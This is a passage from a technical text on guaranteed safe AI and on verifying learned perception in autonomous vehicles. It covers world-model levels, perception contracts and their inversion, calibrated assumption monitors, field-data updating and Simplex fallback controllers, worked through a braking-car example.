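Researchers who want to prove much more general AI systems safe also disagree about how far a proof about a model applies to the world. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach they call guaranteed safe AI, in which a system has three parts besides the AI itself. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof or a probability bound. The guarantee is always relative to the world model, so it corresponds to Ĝ in the rule from Li and colleagues.

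"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. At level 0, the assumptions are only implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a learned black-box simulator, level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model derived soundly from the laws of physics. At level 5, the specification has to hold in every possible world, so no model is needed. A single system can combine levels, for instance by using a strict model of its sensors and a weaker one of people.

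A camera surrogate learned from images belongs at level 1 and has the gap to the real camera described earlier. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) warns that accurate predictions alone do not show that a learned world model is safe to use, because errors elsewhere in the loop can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, a 2026 vision paper, sets a goal of learned world models whose simplification error engineers can measure. Such a measurement would help, but applying it to new conditions would require another assumption about distribution shift.

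*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the software of the Mars lander Perseverance would not cause it to fail. That proof did not cover the landing or hardware faults such as a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software, so perfect code would still leave about 80 percent of the risk.

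Dickson also argues that the most serious AI threats involve surroundings too complex to model and starting conditions that nobody can measure completely. AI may speed up the proofs, but there is much less evidence that it will soon supply the models. Even a correct proof does not show that the user's machine is the one the proof describes. The replacement camera with the shorter focal length is a small example of this.

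Martinez Suñe replied that the approach does not depend on a zero failure rate, since a safety specification can include probabilities. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, adds that a model can be true without being exact. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature, and it doesn't need complete starting conditions. Ammann considers the approach suitable for well-understood areas such as power grids, but less so where outcomes depend on what individuals do.

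Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a car that takes ten steps per second, ε = 0.000001 gives a lower bound of about 0.965 on the probability of staying safe for one hour. But someone has to justify the value of ε, which is as hard to establish by testing as the probability of any other rare event.

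Ammann's reply did not convince Hatfield-Dodds, who had criticized the approach in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In a comment, he called the proposal "vaporware" and doubted that anyone could build a model that is both cautious enough to be true and precise enough to be useful. He also complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains as evidence that the approach is feasible, but powerful AI systems as the reason it is needed. Omohundro, one of the proposal's authors, answered that the aim is to design systems that engineers can verify. Chip designers, for instance, follow rules that make a chip's behavior predictable.

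A simple calculation supports Hatfield-Dodds's doubt where people are involved. In the following case, no assumed maximum pedestrian speed is both safely true and useful. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 meters from the car's lane and may step in front of the car at any time. If pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, the car has one second to stop. Up to 0.1 seconds pass before the next distance estimate, which leaves 0.9 seconds for braking. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it can stop in time from at most 7.2 m/s. But a running child moves faster than 2 m/s. Almost no one moves faster than 10 m/s, so that assumption is safer, but it leaves only 0.1 seconds for braking and the car could drive at no more than 0.8 m/s.

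Brakes, timing and speed measurement do have such limits, and engineers can test them. Omohundro's answer is convincing for these parts because their designers control how they behave. Dickson is right that a proof alone can't establish facts about the physical world, but the definition of guaranteed safe AI already reflects this by making the guarantee relative to a model. People still disagree about how much of A can be supported with evidence, and the answer differs from one assumption to the next.

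Ammann also relies on monitors that switch to a backup when observations deviate from the model. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but that it would be pointless if you really believed in the guarantee. This is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed", but it is less convincing against the method, because the guarantee depends on A, and a monitor can check the observable parts of A.

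### An assumption list for the braking car

The following table covers the braking car at 20 m/s under the contracts from the previous section, which leave a reserve of 0.4 meters. The second column shows when a collision becomes possible if everything else is exactly as assumed.

| Assumption | Collision possible if | Testable before use | Observable in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception overestimates by at most 2.6 m | Overestimate above 3 m | Yes, for the tested conditions | Partly, with a second distance sensor |
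| A new estimate arrives every 0.1 s | Gap above 0.12 s | Yes | Yes, from time stamps |
| The speedometer does not read too low | Error above 0.16 m/s | Yes | Partly, by comparison with satellite positioning |
| The brakes reach full force instantly | Delay above 0.02 s | Yes | Only during braking |
| The car decelerates at 8 m/s² | Deceleration below 7.9 m/s² | Yes, for given tires and surfaces | Only during braking, with hints from rain and temperature sensors |
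| The road does not slope downhill | Slope above 1.3% | Yes, on mapped roads | Yes, with a tilt sensor |
| The camera is the same as in the tests | Focal length more than 1.5% shorter | Yes, with a target at a known distance | Partly, with a second distance sensor |
| The obstacle does not move toward the car | Speed above 0.15 m/s | No | Yes, with radar |
| The obstacle is in view from at least 27 m away | It appears closer than that | No | Only when it is too late |
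| No untested condition causes larger errors | Such a condition occurs | No | Only if it changes the images noticeably |

These limits apply only one at a time, because they all use up the same 0.4 meters. A speedometer that reads 0.1 m/s too low and a downhill slope of 1 percent are each acceptable, but together they can cause a collision.

The assumption about the brakes is false for most cars, whose brakes take longer than 0.02 seconds to reach full force. If the delay is 0.2 seconds, the car travels 4 meters before it starts to slow down. The controller's margin then has to increase from 5 meters to at least 8.6. This error was easy to miss while the assumption was hidden in a formula, but a brake engineer would notice it in the list.

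A larger margin doesn't help when a person steps out 15 meters ahead, since the car needs 25 meters to stop. The designer's only option is to reduce the car's speed wherever something blocks the view. If parked cars hide people until they are 10 meters away, the stopping distance, v²/16 + 0.1v, must not exceed 10 meters, which limits the car to about 11.9 m/s.

The last assumption in the list will always be partly untested. The contract should state how many independent drives support it and which conditions they covered, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk.

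## Checking the contract during operation, when the true state is unknown

The braking car can only partly check its first assumption, about perception error, because in traffic it has only an estimate of the true distance.

Engineers can work around this by calculating which true states are compatible with the estimate, monitoring the assumptions behind the proof, revising the contract with data from the field, or having a simpler controller take over in time. The evening drive from the camera-surrogate example is a useful test for each method. Glare makes perception overestimate the distance by 6 meters on that drive, while the contract used below permits an overestimate of only 3 meters.

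### Inverting the contract

The inverse of a perception contract M gives the true states in which M permits a particular estimate:

M⁻¹(ŝ) = {s : ŝ is in M(s)}

If perception conforms to the contract, the true state is always in this set. The car can then choose an action that is safe for every state in the set.

Suppose the braking car drives at 20 m/s, and the contract permits overestimates of up to 3 meters and underestimates of up to 2. If perception reports 32 meters, the true distance is between 29 and 34 meters. The car needs 25 meters to stop and travels 2 meters before the next estimate. If it doesn't brake now, it will be 27 to 32 meters away at the next check, so it can safely wait at every distance in that range.

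The car has to brake once the shortest compatible distance is 27 meters or less, which happens when the estimate is 30 meters or less. The controller already brakes at that estimate, because its 5-meter margin covers 3 meters of error and 2 meters of travel. Calculating the set explicitly is useful when the error bound depends on conditions. If the contract for fog permits overestimates of 8 meters, an estimate of 32 meters may mean a true distance of 24 meters, which is too short to stop, so in fog the car must start braking at an estimate of 35 meters.

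The inverted contract's caution can make the car brake earlier than necessary. The car may brake with 32 meters left and stop 7 meters short of the obstacle, whereas with perfect perception it would brake at 27 meters or slightly less and stop at most 2 meters short.

It also makes some stops that perfect perception would avoid. Suppose the car plans to change lanes 28 meters before a parked truck. It would never brake for the truck with perfect perception. But with the inverted contract, one check always falls between 28 and 30 meters, where an exact estimate makes the car stop.

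Successive estimates can expose some violations of the contract. Suppose perception reported 41 meters and then, a tenth of a second later, 32 meters. Under the contract, the first estimate implies that the true distance was 38 to 43 meters then and should be 36 to 41 now. The second implies that it is 29 to 34 now. These ranges don't overlap, so if the speed is right and the obstacle is stationary, at least one of the estimates violated the contract.

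In the evening glare, this check does not detect the error, because every estimate is 6 meters too high and the ranges are consistent with each other. When the obstacle is 26 meters away, the car calculates a distance of at least 29 meters and brakes too late.

### Acting on the riskiest state

When the state is a single distance, the shortest compatible distance is the most dangerous. When the state has several parts, Miao and colleagues rank the compatible states with a risk function. If the function ranks s₁ at least as risky as s₂, every action that keeps the system in the invariant from s₁ must also keep it there from s₂. The controller then acts as if the system were in the riskiest compatible state within the invariant. Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the system in the invariant as long as perception conforms to the contract.

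The condition is harder to meet for steering. If the car may be either 0.5 meters left of the lane center or 0.6 meters right of it, the position on the right is closer to the edge. Steering left would correct that position, but it would move the car closer to the left edge if the car is on the left. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk function by trial and error to meet the condition, which doesn't prove that it holds.

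They also learned the inverse from data instead of calculating it from a contract, training a network on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states from three hours of simulated driving. It is a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, so running it repeatedly on the same estimate gives a set of possible true states.

They tested the method on lane keeping and cruise control in 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. All 54 were safe with perfect perception. With learned perception, only the nine in clear weather were safe. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 (73 percent) safe. In the remaining 12, the true state was at times outside the calculated set, so the proof did not apply.

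The results depended strongly on the steering method. The correction recovered 6 of 15 unsafe scenarios with one method, 12 of 15 with another and all 15 with the third. The training data came from drives with one safe controller, so the other controllers may have reached states that the data covered poorly. Some steering methods may also tolerate errors better.

On new data, the calculated set contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time, but the proof requires it to do so at every step. The correction is therefore a worthwhile improvement to an unsafe system, but it does not guarantee safety. It also slowed runs only slightly. The recovered runs took 2.8 percent longer on average than runs with perfect perception. In clear weather, where the system was safe without the correction, runs took 1.0 to 4.6 percent longer.

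### Sets that contain the true value with high probability

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) train a network called an inverse perception contract. It takes the vehicle's own state and the estimate, and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true value with high probability. An ellipsoid covering the whole room would always contain the true value but would be useless, so the training penalizes large ellipsoids as well as those that miss the true value.

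In a test of the method, a small quadcopter had to land on a pad whose position it estimated from camera images. If the ellipsoid fits into a box measuring 10 by 10 by 5 centimeters, the quadcopter lands. Otherwise it flies to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measures again. It landed safely in all ten runs, while a version that treated every estimate as correct failed in nine of ten. The difference is convincing, but ten successes show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in four. The method also relies on the quadcopter's ability to hover until it gets a better measurement, which a car traveling at 20 m/s can't do.

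The main source of error was a delay between the camera images and the position data. The true position fell outside the ellipsoid in 0.19 percent of measurements when the delay was the same as in training, and in 11.05 percent at the longest delay tested. The network has no input that shows the delay, so it can't enlarge the ellipsoid when the delay grows.

A learned inverse can also fail when perception hasn't changed, because it depends on how often each true state occurs. Suppose a detector reports 32 meters for every image of an obstacle at 32 meters and for 1 percent of images of an obstacle at 26 meters. If both distances are equally common in the training data, a report of 32 meters is wrong about 1 percent of the time. If 26 meters is nine times as common as 32 meters in operation, the report is wrong about 8 percent of the time. Inverting a worst-case contract avoids this problem,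 because that contract permits or forbids an estimate regardless of how common the state is.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A car can also monitor the assumptions that the proof relies on. The guard that rejected doubtful images for TaxiNet is a simple example. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents an early method for combining several monitors. Each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption holds, given the observations so far. A monitor is calibrated if, when it reports a confidence of 0.8, its assumption holds 80 percent of the time.

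If safety requires two assumptions and their monitors report m₁ and m₂, the simplest combined confidence is m₁ · m₂. For example, two values of 0.9 give 0.81. Ruchkin and colleagues' error bounds for this product need the following conditions:

- Both monitors are calibrated, up to a known error.
- Among cases with the same combined confidence, the two assumptions hold independently of each other.
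- Once a monitor's output is known, the combined confidence adds no information about its assumption.

Even without independence, the union bound gives a probability of at least 0.8 here, which is close to the product. Independence matters far more if safety requires only one of the two assumptions to hold, as with redundant sensors that a single cause can disable.

Calibration errors also accumulate across monitors. If two monitors' confidences may be off by up to e₁ and e₂ respectively, a combined confidence c guarantees only that both assumptions hold with probability at least (c − e₁)(c − e₂), as long as both factors are positive. For c = 0.9 and errors of 0.05, this lower bound is about 0.72.

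Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on the mountain car and on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Each test had two assumptions, one about the vehicle's state (and, for the car, the sensor noise) and one that its motion matched the model. In some runs, the car's hill was steeper than assumed or one of the underwater vehicle's fins got stuck. The researchers scored each monitor by how often it gave a randomly chosen safe case higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, where guessing would score 0.5.

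| System | Better single monitor | Product of both |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Underwater vehicle | 0.80 | 0.82 |

In the worst confidence range, the product overstated the probability of safety by about 18 percentage points for both systems. A more cautious calibration removed this overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but not for the mountain car. These results fit Ruchkin and colleagues' suggestion to use such monitors for early warning and not for the final judgment of safety.

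Like any test on unlabeled images, a monitor helps in evening glare only if it checks something that the glare changes. If it was calibrated on drives without glare, it may keep reporting high confidence until the car crashes.

### Updating the contract from field data

Engineers can use data from operation to find out where the contract is wrong. The *CUBICS* method (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain at night", and keeps a separate guarantee for each. The data can come from shadow mode, where the component runs in the car but does not influence the driving. Someone still has to determine afterward whether each output was right, for example by labeling the images.

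If a detector has found r people in a situation and missed m, the estimated detection rate is:

(r + 1) / (r + m + 2)

The added numbers represent one imaginary success and one failure, so a single observation can't produce a rate of 0 or 1. When the situation is uncertain, the car divides each observation among the possible situations according to their estimated probabilities. If it estimates an 80 percent chance of rain and a 20 percent chance of dry weather, a missed person counts as 0.8 misses in rain and 0.2 in dry weather.

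In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 observations, the estimates approached the known failure rates. Herd and colleagues then evaluated a current object detector, YOLOv12, on a public dataset of driving images. These are some of the results for people:

| Conditions | People in the images | Detected | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combined | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 |
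| Clear, day | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 |

The combined rate does not show the poor result in fog at dawn or dusk. That result is based on only 22 people, so the actual rate in those conditions could be roughly 10 to 45 percent, and the range is wider if several of them appear in the same image. Even so, an engineer has good reason to exclude these conditions until more data are available.

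Mistakes about the situation can hide such a result again. Suppose the car assigns a 1 percent belief to fog at dawn or dusk whenever it is a clear day. The 4,242 observations from clear days then add about 28 detections and 15 misses to the foggy situation. Its estimated detection rate rises from 0.25 to 0.51, and the measure of uncertainty that Herd and colleagues use falls from 0.083 to 0.030. In this example, confusing the situations both blurs the difference between them and causes overconfidence, although Herd and colleagues conclude that such confusion mainly blurs differences and does not cause overconfidence. For rare situations, it would be safer to count only observations whose conditions someone has confirmed.

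Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that the method never reduces the weight of old observations, even if the detector's performance changes, and that it can't cover situations nobody listed. It treats a missed pedestrian nearby the same as one far away. To update a perception contract with this method, an engineer should define success as an error within r(s).

The evening glare would fall under "clear, dawn or dusk", along with all the evenings when the sun is behind the car, so a few large errors would hardly change that category's error rate. Even a separate entry for low sun would reveal the problem only after the errors had occurred. Such errors are harmless in shadow mode, but if the component is already driving the car, the first one may cause a crash.

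### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture is designed on the assumption that the learned component will sometimes fail. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a capable but unverified controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which one is in charge. The safe controller can be very limited; in a car, it may do nothing but brake.

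The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. For the braking car at 20 m/s, a monitor that measures the exact distance ten times a second must switch at 27 meters at the latest. For more complicated systems, Zheng and colleagues propose choosing the moment by running reachability analysis during operation. The analysis has to finish within the time available.

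Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, state the conditions for the guarantee:

- Every action that passes the monitor's check is really safe.
- The system starts in a set of states where a safe action is always available, and each safe action leads to another state in the set.
- The check and the safe controller operate only in conditions for which engineers have verified them.

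The smaller this set of states, the earlier the safe controller has to intervene. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues therefore calculate the safe region for the current context and choose among several safe controllers, which gives the learned controller more freedom (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026).

If the monitor relies on the same camera estimate as the learned controller, it fails in the evening glare too. An earlier design, *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), uses a laser sensor and a classical algorithm without learned parts. The paper derives the distance at which this algorithm always detects an obstacle of a given height. If the laser finds an obstacle in the car's path that the learned detector has missed, the car brakes.

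The guaranteed detection distance also limits the speed. If D is the distance available for stopping, a the deceleration and L the delay before braking, the highest safe speed is:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In their simulation, the result was 17.71 m/s for a stationary sedan, with a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 seconds. Stopping from that speed takes only about 21 meters, although the laser's range was 100 meters. Below that speed, the car did as well with artificially missed obstacles as when it braked from the start. The braking car from the example needs 27 meters to stop from 20 m/s, including the 2 meters between checks, so it would have to slow to about 17.5 m/s to use this backup.

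At that speed, the backup also handles the glare. In tests on recorded data, Bansal, Kim and colleagues accepted distance overestimates of up to 5 percent plus 10 centimeters. Under that tolerance, an obstacle that the laser measures at 21 meters and the camera at 27 meters counts as missed, and the car brakes in time.

The drawback is again needless stops. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues placed an obstacle in a neighboring lane. Without the backup, the car completed all ten runs. With the older backup design, it completed one, because the laser algorithm has no lane information. When the backup also used the learned system's lane detection, the car completed seven, and there were no collisions.

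That improvement depends on correct lane detection. The proof covers cases where only obstacle detection fails, but glare could disable both. A system that uses learned lane information in its backup therefore needs separate evidence that the two detectors rarely fail together. Both designs also assume that sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away.

The laser algorithm's own contract can also be false. According to Bansal, Kim and colleagues, haze reduces a laser's range to about a tenth and dense fog to about a hundredth. With their numbers, the safe speed falls to about 12 m/s in haze and 3.6 m/s in dense fog. If the car doesn't recognize the dense fog and continues at 17.7 m/s, the laser may not detect an obstacle until it is about a meter away. The backup therefore needs a separate measurement of visibility, and the car should slow down whenever that measurement is missing.
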